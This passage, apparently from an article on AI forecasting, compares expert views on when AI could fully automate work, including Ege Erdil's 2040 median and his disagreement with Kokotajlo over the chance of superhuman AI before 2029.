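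Davidson read the same METR report as Lifland and colleagues but is less sure than they are that automation would lead to ever faster progress, and thinks it "could still go either way". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, also allows for progress either slowing down or speeding up.

Ege Erdil, an economist and AI researcher, gives the longest forecast, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. On that forecast, AI companies would probably go through a decade or more of slower growth in compute before AI could do all the work. In a debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
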